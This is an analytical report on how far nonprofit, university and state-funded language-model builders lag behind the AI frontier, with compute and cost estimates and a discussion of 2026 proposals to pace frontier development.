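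Ai2 still describes its mission the same way. In May, its spokesperson told GeekWire that a "small number" of people had left and that the institute was still developing a fully open AI ecosystem. On 30 November, Ai2 again said its commitment to accessible research was unchanged. Its stated mission, to advance AI in the open for the common good, doesn't require a model near the frontier, so what it builds could change without the mission changing.

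Some new money has gone to applications. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections. The grant is substantial for one scientific project, but it does not reduce Olmo's lag behind the frontier.

### What Ai2 could train on its new cluster

Ai2 started using the OMAI cluster, which has Nvidia B300 chips, in May 2026. The Olmo team plans to use it for language, multimodal and scientific models. Its research lead, Iz Beltagy, who had recently returned to Ai2, listed "scaled pretraining" among the plans.

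The models released since then have been small. The largest of the Olmicro models has 2.7 billion weights. A day after their release, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a research agent with 4 billion weights, which searches for information and writes up what it finds. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments.

Olmicro's training figures give an idea of what the hardware could do. Training the largest version took about a week on 16 machines with eight B300 chips each, according to Ai2, and used 5.27 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that is

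6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (5.27 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

At the same rate, those 128 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, about twice the compute of Olmo 3 32B if Olmo 3 trained on 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 therefore probably has enough chips to train a larger successor to Olmo 3, so the absence of one is due more to its priorities and loss of staff than to a lack of chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips more than 22 years.

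Renting enough chips to finish such a run quickly would cost about $100 million, or two thirds of the OMAI award. This assumes a price of $4 per chip-hour and Olmicro's rate, at which 10²⁶ operations take about 25 million chip-hours. If experiments took up 82% of the total effort, as Ai2 estimates they sometimes do, the whole project would cost roughly $560 million.

### Marin's 535-billion-parameter model

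Marin is now a more serious attempt to approach the frontier than anything Ai2 has released since Olmo 3. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and in 2025 it joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded to bring frontier AI capabilities to universities. Open Athena employs all the engineers who work on Marin full time. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that their number rose from one to ten in about a year.

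The team had trained its earlier models on donated Google chips. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a single researcher kept one run going all summer, moving it between chips that Google could reclaim at any time. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, paid for the new model's compute.

The gift provided 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from mid-July 2026, and the team wanted the best model it could produce by December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how this deadline shaped the design. The team planned about 25 days for preparation and 80 for training, with 15 in reserve. Every week it considered whether spending another week on making the software faster would produce a better model than starting training immediately. It also stayed close to designs it had already trained without trouble, because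 a failed run would have used up the donated computing time.

Marin finished pretraining on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date announced at the launch. The model has 535 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In this case it uses 23 billion, and those are the ones that count when estimating compute:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

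So despite its size, the model needed less than 40% as much compute as the first Apertus. The table compares the model with Marin's earlier runs.

| Marin model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| First large mixture-of-experts model | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ |
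| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The compute used for Marin's largest run thus doubled in a little over a year, well short of 4.5-fold. But Hall reports that better methods let the team train the 129-billion-weight model with 6.7 times less compute than its earlier recipe would have needed, although the actual speed-up on the available chips was only 3.6-fold. If the new model kept the full efficiency gain, Marin's effective compute grew about 13-fold. By the lag formula, Marin's pretraining lag is growing by two and a half to four months a year, more slowly than the estimate for Apertus.

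### How good the new Marin model could be

Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B used about twice as much compute as Marin 535B and scores 145.8 on the ECI. With half the compute and the same methods, Marin should score about 3 points lower, at 143. If Marin also benefited from a full year of progress that made methods six times better, it would gain 7 points and reach 150, the level of GPT-5. The frontier passed 143 in April 2025 and 150 in August 2025, so Marin would be about 16 to 20 months behind if it came out in early December 2026.

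Even the shorter of these lags is at least as long as Olmo 3's at release. Both estimates also assume that Marin's post-training is as good as Alibaba's, which is doubtful. In October 2026 the Marin team released Snowball, its first model with serious post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts it nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. In the team's tests, Snowball ranked slightly above gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released almost 15 months earlier, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The lag behind the best closed models must be longer still.

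Feuer says that very little good data for reinforcement learning is publicly available. To get around this, some young companies buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. Marin publishes its work as it goes, so buying private data would defeat much of its purpose. Outside researchers at Berkeley and at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany helped the project by improving Snowball's ability to operate a computer and correct its own mistakes.

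Marin's lag also depends on whether the donations continue. Hall says the foundation's grant supports Marin's compute "over the coming year". Borrelli (2026), in *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day*, reports that the foundation's mandatory giving will rise as its Nvidia stake grows. US private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, so a lasting gain of $2.3 billion would add about $115 million to its required annual giving. But the foundation doesn't have to spend that money on Marin, and a fall in Nvidia's share price would reverse the gain.

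These amounts are small for such a foundation. At the same assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, 768 chips for 80 days cost about $6 million. One wealthy donor could afford a tenfold increase in Marin's compute, but could not afford to repeat that increase for several years.

Biology models cost far less to train. Open Athena's team has also built a DNA model with 1 billion weights that is competitive with Evo 2 while using about 1,980 times less training compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Training the DNA model took about 10²¹ FLOP. If the comparison holds across the tasks that matter, a university laboratory can stay near the frontier for some biology models on an ordinary research budget.

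### Public supercomputers in Europe

State-funded builders often get computing time for free, so their cash budgets understate their resources. Switzerland's federal institutes of technology set aside CHF 20 million for the Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus, for 2025 to 2028. The initiative also uses the Alps supercomputer, which is worth much more to it than that. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which would rent for about $175 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

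Still, Alps is too small for Apertus to keep up through larger training runs. The project would need a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2027 to have held its lag steady since the first version. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is optimistic, that would take

(1.4 × 10²⁶) / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 405 days. The team would need the whole machine for more than a year, but it shares Alps with weather forecasters and scientists from many other fields. A successor trained from scratch could still be considerably better than Apertus 1.5 without being anywhere near that large.

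OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU. Its roughly 20 members include universities, computing centres and companies. The budget excludes much of the value of the supercomputer time, but about €12 million a year is very little for staff and data if the project aims to compete with leading companies.

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is more ambitious. It offers time on European supercomputers to train an open model with at least 400 billion weights. The builder may well be a subsidised company rather than a noncommercial organisation, though the model would still be open. The target is less demanding than it sounds, since Marin has already trained a model with 535 billion weights using less compute than Apertus took.

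### State programmes in Asia and the Gulf

Governments in Asia and the Gulf support both public institutes and companies. A subsidised company can usually sign an agreement for itself, while a public institute may have to wait for its ministry's approval. The table's figures come from the programmes' announcements, mostly from 2025, and some have probably changed.

| Country and builder | Public body or company | Announced support | Largest model or target |
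|---|---|---|---|
| India, BharatGen | public universities led by IIT Bombay | about $110 million | up to 1 trillion weights |
| India, Sarvam | subsidised company | 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months | 105 billion weights |
| South Korea, five teams | led by subsidised companies | about $390 million | 95% of the performance of leading foreign models |
| Japan, National Institute of Informatics | public institute | government-funded computing | 172 billion weights |
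| China, Shanghai AI Laboratory | state-backed laboratory | total unknown | 1 trillion weights |
| United Arab Emirates, IFM | institute at a state-backed university | total unknown | 375 billion weights |

South Korea has the most explicit target, which is to reach 95% of a leading model's score. In August 2025 its government chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages, concentrating chips and money on the rest. A model that met the target could still lag by many months, because a small difference near the top can take a long time to close. Companies such as LG and SK Telecom led the teams, so their success would be weak evidence of what noncommercial builders can do.

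BharatGen is closer to the kind of builder at issue here. But we can't judge the ambition of a trillion-weight model without knowing how many tokens it is trained on and what share of its weights is used for each token. For example, the Japanese institute trained its 172-billion-weight model on 2.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used for the much smaller Apertus model.

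In the Gulf, IFM has become a more important builder of large models than TII. Before K2 Horizon, it trained K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights, on 12 trillion tokens. That took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of Apertus. Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, also has state money, but it is a company that sells AI services.

The Shanghai laboratory built its 2025 model, Intern-S1, on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. This saved it the cost of the training Alibaba had already done. A state institute with a modest budget can use this approach to start close to the best open models from companies, and then only has to keep up with new releases.

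### US government plans for open models

The US government wants more open models, but most of the money announced in 2026 is not for building them. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science (Constantin, 2026, *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*). This is 32 times NSF's share of the Ai2 award. Credits usually pay for the use of a company's chips or models, so the donation may do more to increase scientists' reliance on closed models than to help anyone train open ones.

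Nvidia separately committed $1 billion to US science over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). That averages $200 million a year, more than six times the average annual value of the OMAI award, so it could make a difference if a large part went to one open-model project. If the money were spread across many laboratories, it would mostly pay for research that uses AI.

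Universities are also buying their own chips. In March 2026, Harvard's Kempner Institute announced an expansion to 1,144 graphics chips, and its executive director said that very few academic institutions offered so much computing to a community of its size (John 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). Marin used fewer chips for its largest run, but it had them all for one project, while a university cluster has to serve many researchers.

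Supporters of open models consider these budgets and plans insufficient. In September 2026, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University called for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" to develop open models in the United States, according to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). In the statement, the group appeals to government, industry and universities but commits no money of its own.

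### Spending compared with OpenAI's

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The figure is two years old and excludes salaries, so it probably understates what a leading company spends today.

| Spender | Total | Average per year | OpenAI's 2024 research compute divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and training compute | – | $5 billion | 1 |
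| Ai2's OMAI award | $152 million over five years | $30 million | about 160 |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million over three years | about $14 million | about 350 |
| Swiss AI Initiative, cash only | CHF 20 million over four years | about $6 million | about 800 |

If Ai2, OpenEuroLLM, the Swiss initiative and BharatGen each spent all their multi-year funding in one year, they would spend about $330 million in total, a fifteenth of what OpenAI spent. Free supercomputer time narrows the gap, but even the full assumed rental value of the Alps supercomputer is less than a twentieth of OpenAI's spending.

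A builder doesn't necessarily need $5 billion a year to come close, because OpenAI pays for many experiments and for models it never releases, and a follower can learn from published results. The cost of a single 10²⁶ run is a better guide to what a follower needs. That run would cost about $100 million at Olmicro's rate, or about $240 million at the rate Marin achieved with its much larger model. Adding experiments in the proportion Ai2 describes brings the total to between $560 million and $1.3 billion.

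### Which builders could catch up

No single nonprofit grant described here could pay for a project of that size. The Fund for Science and Technology could pay for between two and five of them if it spent its entire endowment, but it seems to be moving away from funding such projects. Ai2 is therefore very likely to keep falling further behind in general capability, unless its new cluster produces a much larger Olmo soon. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM probably will too, though more efficient methods could slow this. Marin has the best record of growth among the nonprofits, but it would need another donor, or a much larger gift from the same one, to train its next model at ten times the scale.

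A wealthy state could easily afford the project. Abu Dhabi already has chips, an experienced team at IFM and a government that wants prominent open models. China has state laboratories that can build on some of the world's best open weights and recruit from the same universities as Moonshot and DeepSeek. For either country, spending a billion dollars would depend more on political will than on money, and a decision to do it could change the outlook within a year or two.

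Any builder could also copy the Shanghai laboratory and start from a company's open weights. On 3 December 2026, the best of these were 93 days behind the frontier. A nonprofit that spent three months improving such a model, without losing any of its abilities, would be about six months behind, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Ai2, Marin and the Swiss universities have little reason to do this with their main models, because they couldn't publish the original training data and would lose the openness that justifies their work. That reason doesn't apply to a state institute that cares more about capability than full openness.

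## Falcon 180B and other brief approaches to the frontier

TII's Falcon 180B is probably the closest a noncommercial builder has come to the language frontier with a model trained from scratch. When it came out in September 2023, it was roughly level with the best open-weight model and six to nine months behind the closed frontier. TII had started writing its training software only 13 months earlier, so a state institute can close much of the gap quickly. But Falcon 180B was much weaker than GPT-4, and TII's later models have fallen further behind. Other builders have achieved similar lags at far lower cost by further training a company's open-weight model, so their lag depends on the company's.

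### The training run

Falcon 180B has 180 billion weights, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give the training compute as 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so the total is

43,500 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The usual approximation from weights and tokens gives the same result. TII used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, for about 7 million chip-hours, according to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023). That is 71 days with all 4,096 chips running. At an assumed $2 to $4 per chip-hour, those hours would have cost $14 million to $28 million.

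TII published Falcon 180B's weights under its own licence, which allows commercial use but restricts irresponsible uses. It had released the smaller Falcon models under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. TII also released 600 billion tokens of its web data but kept its training software private, so Falcon 180B was open-weight but not fully open.

### Falcon 180B against GPT-4

At the launch, the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) ranked Falcon 180B "just behind" GPT-4 and level with PaLM 2 Large, the Google model that then powered the chatbot Bard. The technical report goes further and calls it one of the three best language models in the world. Its own results don't support "just behind":

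| Test | What it covers | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible ending to a short description | 85.5% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| ARC Challenge | school science questions | 85.2% | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 70.0% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 48.1% | 35.4% | 67.0% |

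Winogrande was the only test on which Falcon 180B nearly matched GPT-4. On MMLU, the broadest of these tests, it scored less than a point above GPT-3.5. It was well below GPT-3.5 at programming, and only 3% of its training data was code.

Falcon 180B looks better against PaLM 2 Large, averaging 77.1 to the Google model's 77.5. But most of the tasks were older tests of reading and common sense that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020, and they are a weak measure of how useful a chatbot is. TII itself had evidence of this, because when 15 people rated answers from several versions of Falcon 40B, they least liked the version that had done best on a standard set of language tests.

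TII's ranking also leaves out Anthropic's Claude 2, released two months before Falcon 180B. Epoch AI gives Falcon 180B an ECI score of 111.1, compared with 119.5 for Claude 2 and 126.0 for the original GPT-4.

It is doubtful that Falcon 180B was even the best open model. It was only just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 in Hugging Face's ranking of open models. On the ECI, the larger Llama 2 model scores 113.1, two points more than Falcon 180B, but the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. It seems fairest to call the two models equal, though Meta used less than a quarter as much compute.

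### The lag in September 2023

Among closed models with an ECI score, GPT-4 is the earliest that scores higher than Falcon 180B. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and Falcon 180B on 6 September, so the lag was at least 176 days, or nearly six months.

Nine months is probably a better estimate. GPT-4 was 15 points above Falcon 180B, so another closed model had probably reached Falcon's level earlier. The most likely one is the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, 280 days before Falcon 180B. That version has no ECI score, but the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 112.9, slightly more than Falcon 180B.

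These lags make Falcon 180B look closer to GPT-4 than it was, because the frontier had just jumped unusually far beyond Falcon's level. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's score seems to have been Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 497 days after GPT-4. Falcon 180B's lag in months was short enough to call it near the frontier, but it was only about as good as the best open models and clearly worse than the best closed one.

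Compute explains about half of the 15-point ECI gap between Falcon 180B and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5.5 times as much as Falcon 180B. If ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points, as it does with more recent models, the extra compute accounts for roughly 7 points. The rest must come from methods and data, including post-training. TII put most of its effort into pretraining and left thorough post-training for later.

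### What made the run possible

Abu Dhabi's government paid for the training run through its research council, and TII could rent Amazon's chips instead of first building a supercomputer. TII also had to write its own training software. The connections between Amazon's machines were slower than those in a purpose-built supercomputer, and a common way of dividing the work among chips did not scale well over these slower connections.

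That software ran 64 copies of the model at once, each on different text and spread over 64 chips, according to Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-180B*. Within a copy, it divided the layers into eight groups and split each layer among eight chips. It also had to handle hardware failures, since 4,096 chips accumulate more than 11 years of use in a day. Faulty memory could silently ruin calculations, so the team ran test multiplications each time it started the cluster. Nine times, the model's error suddenly jumped, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the next billion tokens.

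TII also saved time by copying most of its architecture from PaLM, which Google had described in detail in 2022. It avoided designs that nobody had tested at scale. For training data, the team found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as collections of books and papers, which are harder to assemble. TII started on the software in August 2022, began training the first Falcon models in December and finished the series in the first half of 2023.

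A builder trying this today would have to copy mainly from Chinese companies, because the leading US companies no longer publish such complete recipes.

### Why the later Falcon models are smaller

The technical report suggests one reason for the change. Models with more weights cost more to run, and Falcon 180B typically needed eight large chips. Training a smaller model for longer can give similar quality and cost less to run. TII had trained Falcon 180B on only about 19 tokens per weight, partly because the team didn't know at the start how much data it would have. For future large models, Almazrouei and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 trillion tokens, three to four times as many as they used for Falcon 180B.

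TII followed that advice with smaller models. In December 2024 it released Falcon 3, whose version with 7 billion weights had trained on 14 trillion tokens. Falcon-H1 followed in May 2025, and its largest version had 34 billion weights and trained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that is

6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

almost exactly the compute of Falcon 180B. TII had not cut its largest training run, but it hadn't enlarged it in 20 months either. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's largest run grew about 18-fold, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

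TII reported that the largest Falcon-H1 model matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which scores 129.4 on the ECI. The first closed model to score higher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 335 days before Falcon-H1. If that comparison holds, TII's lag had grown to about 11 months.

Losing staff probably also played a part. The technical report credits Baptiste Pannier, Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay with the pretraining, and all three left to found the company Adaptive ML. Ai2 similarly lost the core of its Olmo team after Olmo 3. A small group can evidently train a competitive model, but the institute may be unable to train another when they leave.

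TII's latest models are not attempts at the frontier. Falcon-Emirati, the dialect model that Alsuwaidi introduced in October 2026, has 7 billion weights (الاتحاد, *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026), about 4% as many as Falcon 180B. A day after Falcon-Emirati's release, TII presented a speech recognition model in *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026). Both may be useful in the Emirates without having much general capability.

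Repeating Falcon 180B's 2023 training run would achieve little now. Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At 20 a month, it could perform all the computation used to train Falcon 180B in about six and a half hours.

Falcon 180B therefore shows that noncommercial builders can catch up quickly, but it is weak evidence that they will stay close. A single large run shortens the lag only once. To keep it short, TII would have had to pay for a much larger run every year or two and keep the people who could carry it out.

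### BLOOM, GLM-130B and GPT-NeoX-20B

Earlier noncommercial builders tried to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, having trained it with less than a third of the compute used for GPT-3. Two larger projects followed that summer.

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion weights, one billion more than GPT-3, and was trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's, but the model was weaker. BLOOM did notably worse than other models of its scale in tests by Almazrouei and colleagues, who suspect that this was due to the share of non-English text and a cautious design choice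 that made training more stable.

Tsinghua University did better with GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese that it released in August 2022. Training its 130 billion weights on 400 billion tokens would have taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3. Tsinghua reported that it scored 44.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3's 43.9%. By then GPT-3 was 26 months old, and Google had published a score of 69.3% for PaLM four months earlier.

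| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Leading closed model | Closed model's compute relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM | about 6 times |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.1 × 10²³ | PaLM | about 8 times |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 | about 5.5 times |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-5 | about 10 times |

Noncommercial builders have thus sometimes come within a factor of ten of a leading model's compute. But the last row understates how far Apertus was behind, because GPT-5 was not the largest training run of its time. Grok 4 used about 75 times as much compute as Apertus.

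GLM-130B also shows how a successful university project can become commercial. Zhipu, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2019, provided the compute. The company is now called Z.ai and makes GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models for hacking. A university's early success may therefore matter to an agreement mainly because of the company that grows out of it.

### Starting from a company's open weights

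Three projects from 2025 show how far a builder can get by training a company's model further instead of starting from scratch.

Ai2 released **Tülu 3 405B** on 30 January 2025. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute used for Falcon 180B. Ai2 trained the model further, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The last stage used 256 chips, whereas Meta had used up to 16,000 for pretraining.

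In Ai2's tests, Tülu 3 405B performed about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It was 262 days behind the frontier if we compare it with GPT-4o. If it was as good as DeepSeek-V3, which has a higher ECI score, it was 140 days behind, because the first closed models at that level were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Olmo 2 32B, which Ai2 trained from scratch and released six weeks later, was about 13 months behind, so Ai2 was four to eight months closer to the frontier when it used Meta's weights.

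IFM, the institute behind K2 Horizon, released **K2 Think** with G42 in September 2025. IFM built it by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, then almost a year old, to reason at length. IFM reported that this fairly small model could compete in mathematics with much larger ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus, soon disputed the result in a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that

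- about half of the 173 problems in one of the four mathematics tests also appeared in the training data, and that test made up about two thirds of the overall score;
- K2 Think had three attempts at each problem and help from a second model, while its competitors had one attempt and no help;
- some competitors ran at settings below their best.

In the researchers' tests under equal conditions, K2 Think did well for its size but was clearly behind both larger models. The first objection alone makes IFM's average unusable as a measure of the lag. Builders can easily make such errors when they train a model further for a narrow goal, because they look for practice problems that resemble the tests.

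**Intern-S1.** Shanghai AI Laboratory released this scientific model, which adds a part that processes images to Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, in July 2025. It uses about 28 billion weights per token, so the 5 trillion tokens of extra training took roughly

6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

a little over a sixth of what Alibaba had spent on Qwen3. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 beat the best closed models at some specialised tasks, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule. On general reasoning it claimed only to be competitive with other open models. A builder that adapts company weights can therefore lead in a narrow field while remaining months behind in general capability.

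### Why the lag depends on the base model

The lag of an adapted model has three parts:

L = L_b + T − G

L_b is how far the company's model was behind the frontier when it came out. T is the time between its release and the adapted model's release. G is the improvement from the extra training, measured in months or days of frontier progress. An adapted model reaches the frontier only if G is at least as large as L_b + T.

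The table applies this to the three projects. The lags come from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, except for Llama's 71 days, which is Raschka's figure.

| Adapted model | Base model | L_b | T | Lag with no improvement (L_b + T) | Lag if the builder's comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | 191 days | 262 days | 140 to 262 days |
| K2 Think | Qwen2.5 32B | at least 89 days | 357 days | at least 446 days | 266 days, in mathematics |
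| Intern-S1 | Qwen3 235B, April version | 133 days | 88 days | 221 days | no claim about general capability |

K2 Think's lag in the last column assumes that it matched gpt-oss-120b, which ETH Zurich's tests contradict. Even if it had matched that model, it would have been almost nine months behind, mostly because its base model was so old.

T was the largest part of the lag for Tülu 3 and K2 Think. A builder can shorten T by working quickly and choosing a recent base, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose L_b was only 64 days.

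The company can also overtake the builder in the meantime. The week Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, Alibaba published a new version of Qwen3 that scores 6 points higher than the April version. Anyone who needed a general model could download that one instead.

G may be shrinking. K2 Think could gain a lot because its base model predates the period when most open models were trained to reason at length. Companies now do much of this training before they release a model, which leaves less for a nonprofit to add. Large gains are still possible in fields the company has neglected, as with Intern-S1 in chemistry.

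### What company weights do not provide

A team that starts from another developer's weights gets a capable model but not the means to produce the next one. If it only does post-training, it doesn't learn how to keep thousands of chips working or choose trillions of tokens of data. If companies stop publishing weights, the team's base model will keep getting older, and only G can offset that.

Companies do sometimes stop releasing model weights. Meta supplied the base for Tülu 3, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API, along with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max from May. Other companies, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have so far kept releasing open models, but a nonprofit can't control whether they continue. IFM has reduced its dependence on such companies by training its own base models, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon.

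The builder also can't inspect the company's pretraining data, so it can't fully explain where an unwanted behaviour came from. Some licences restrict use, although Epoch AI classifies the weights of several leading Chinese models as unrestricted.

Rules based on training compute can easily miss adapted models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Llama 3.1 405B but not versions that others have trained further, such as Tülu 3 405B. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Intern-S1 used about half that share. If an agreement between developers used a similar rule, the company that published the weights would be responsible for the original model, but the institute that improved it might have no obligations.

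## What proposals to slow frontier AI ask of developers behind it

Most of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI would bind only the leading companies, not Ai2, Marin or the Swiss universities at their current level. A 2025 draft treaty, however, would ban training runs of a size that these developers have already completed. Whether a developer far behind the frontier can defeat an agreement's purpose depends on which agreement governments and companies adopt.

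### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, pacing does not require developers working below that level to slow down.

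In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

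Amodei wants companies to spend more time on safety without stopping training. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The nonprofits and universities that build language models are not frontier companies, so the evaluators and the limits on progress would not apply to them. IFM and TII would escape the limits even if they caught up, because they are in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Only coordination between governments would cover them, and that is probably the hardest part of the plan. This gap matters because the noncommercial builders with the best chance of catching up are in Abu Dhabi and China.

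In an earlier statement, which Anthropic published in July, Amodei opposed banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, since developers can't easily add safeguards or withdraw the weights. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia. Under such a rule, Apertus would be exempt because it is weak, but a much stronger successor would have to be tested.

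Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US government's voluntary safety review exempts open-weight models from US companies. An exemption based on how a developer releases a model, rather than on what the model can do, would cover even an open-weight model at the frontier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei notes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models", a phrase that may not cover weights a nonprofit gives away. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, so Ai2 and Marin might have to meet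 state requirements beyond those in a federal law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A university might reasonably hesitate to accept limits that the leading companies wrote for themselves.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed a more specific limit in November, based on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. For each token in the test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

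loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25% its loss would be 1.39. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e^loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models so that developers could start to compare their progress. OpenAI measured them on its own source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the current frontier would therefore start to restrict OpenAI in about four months at the recent rate, compared with more than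 two years at the earlier rate.

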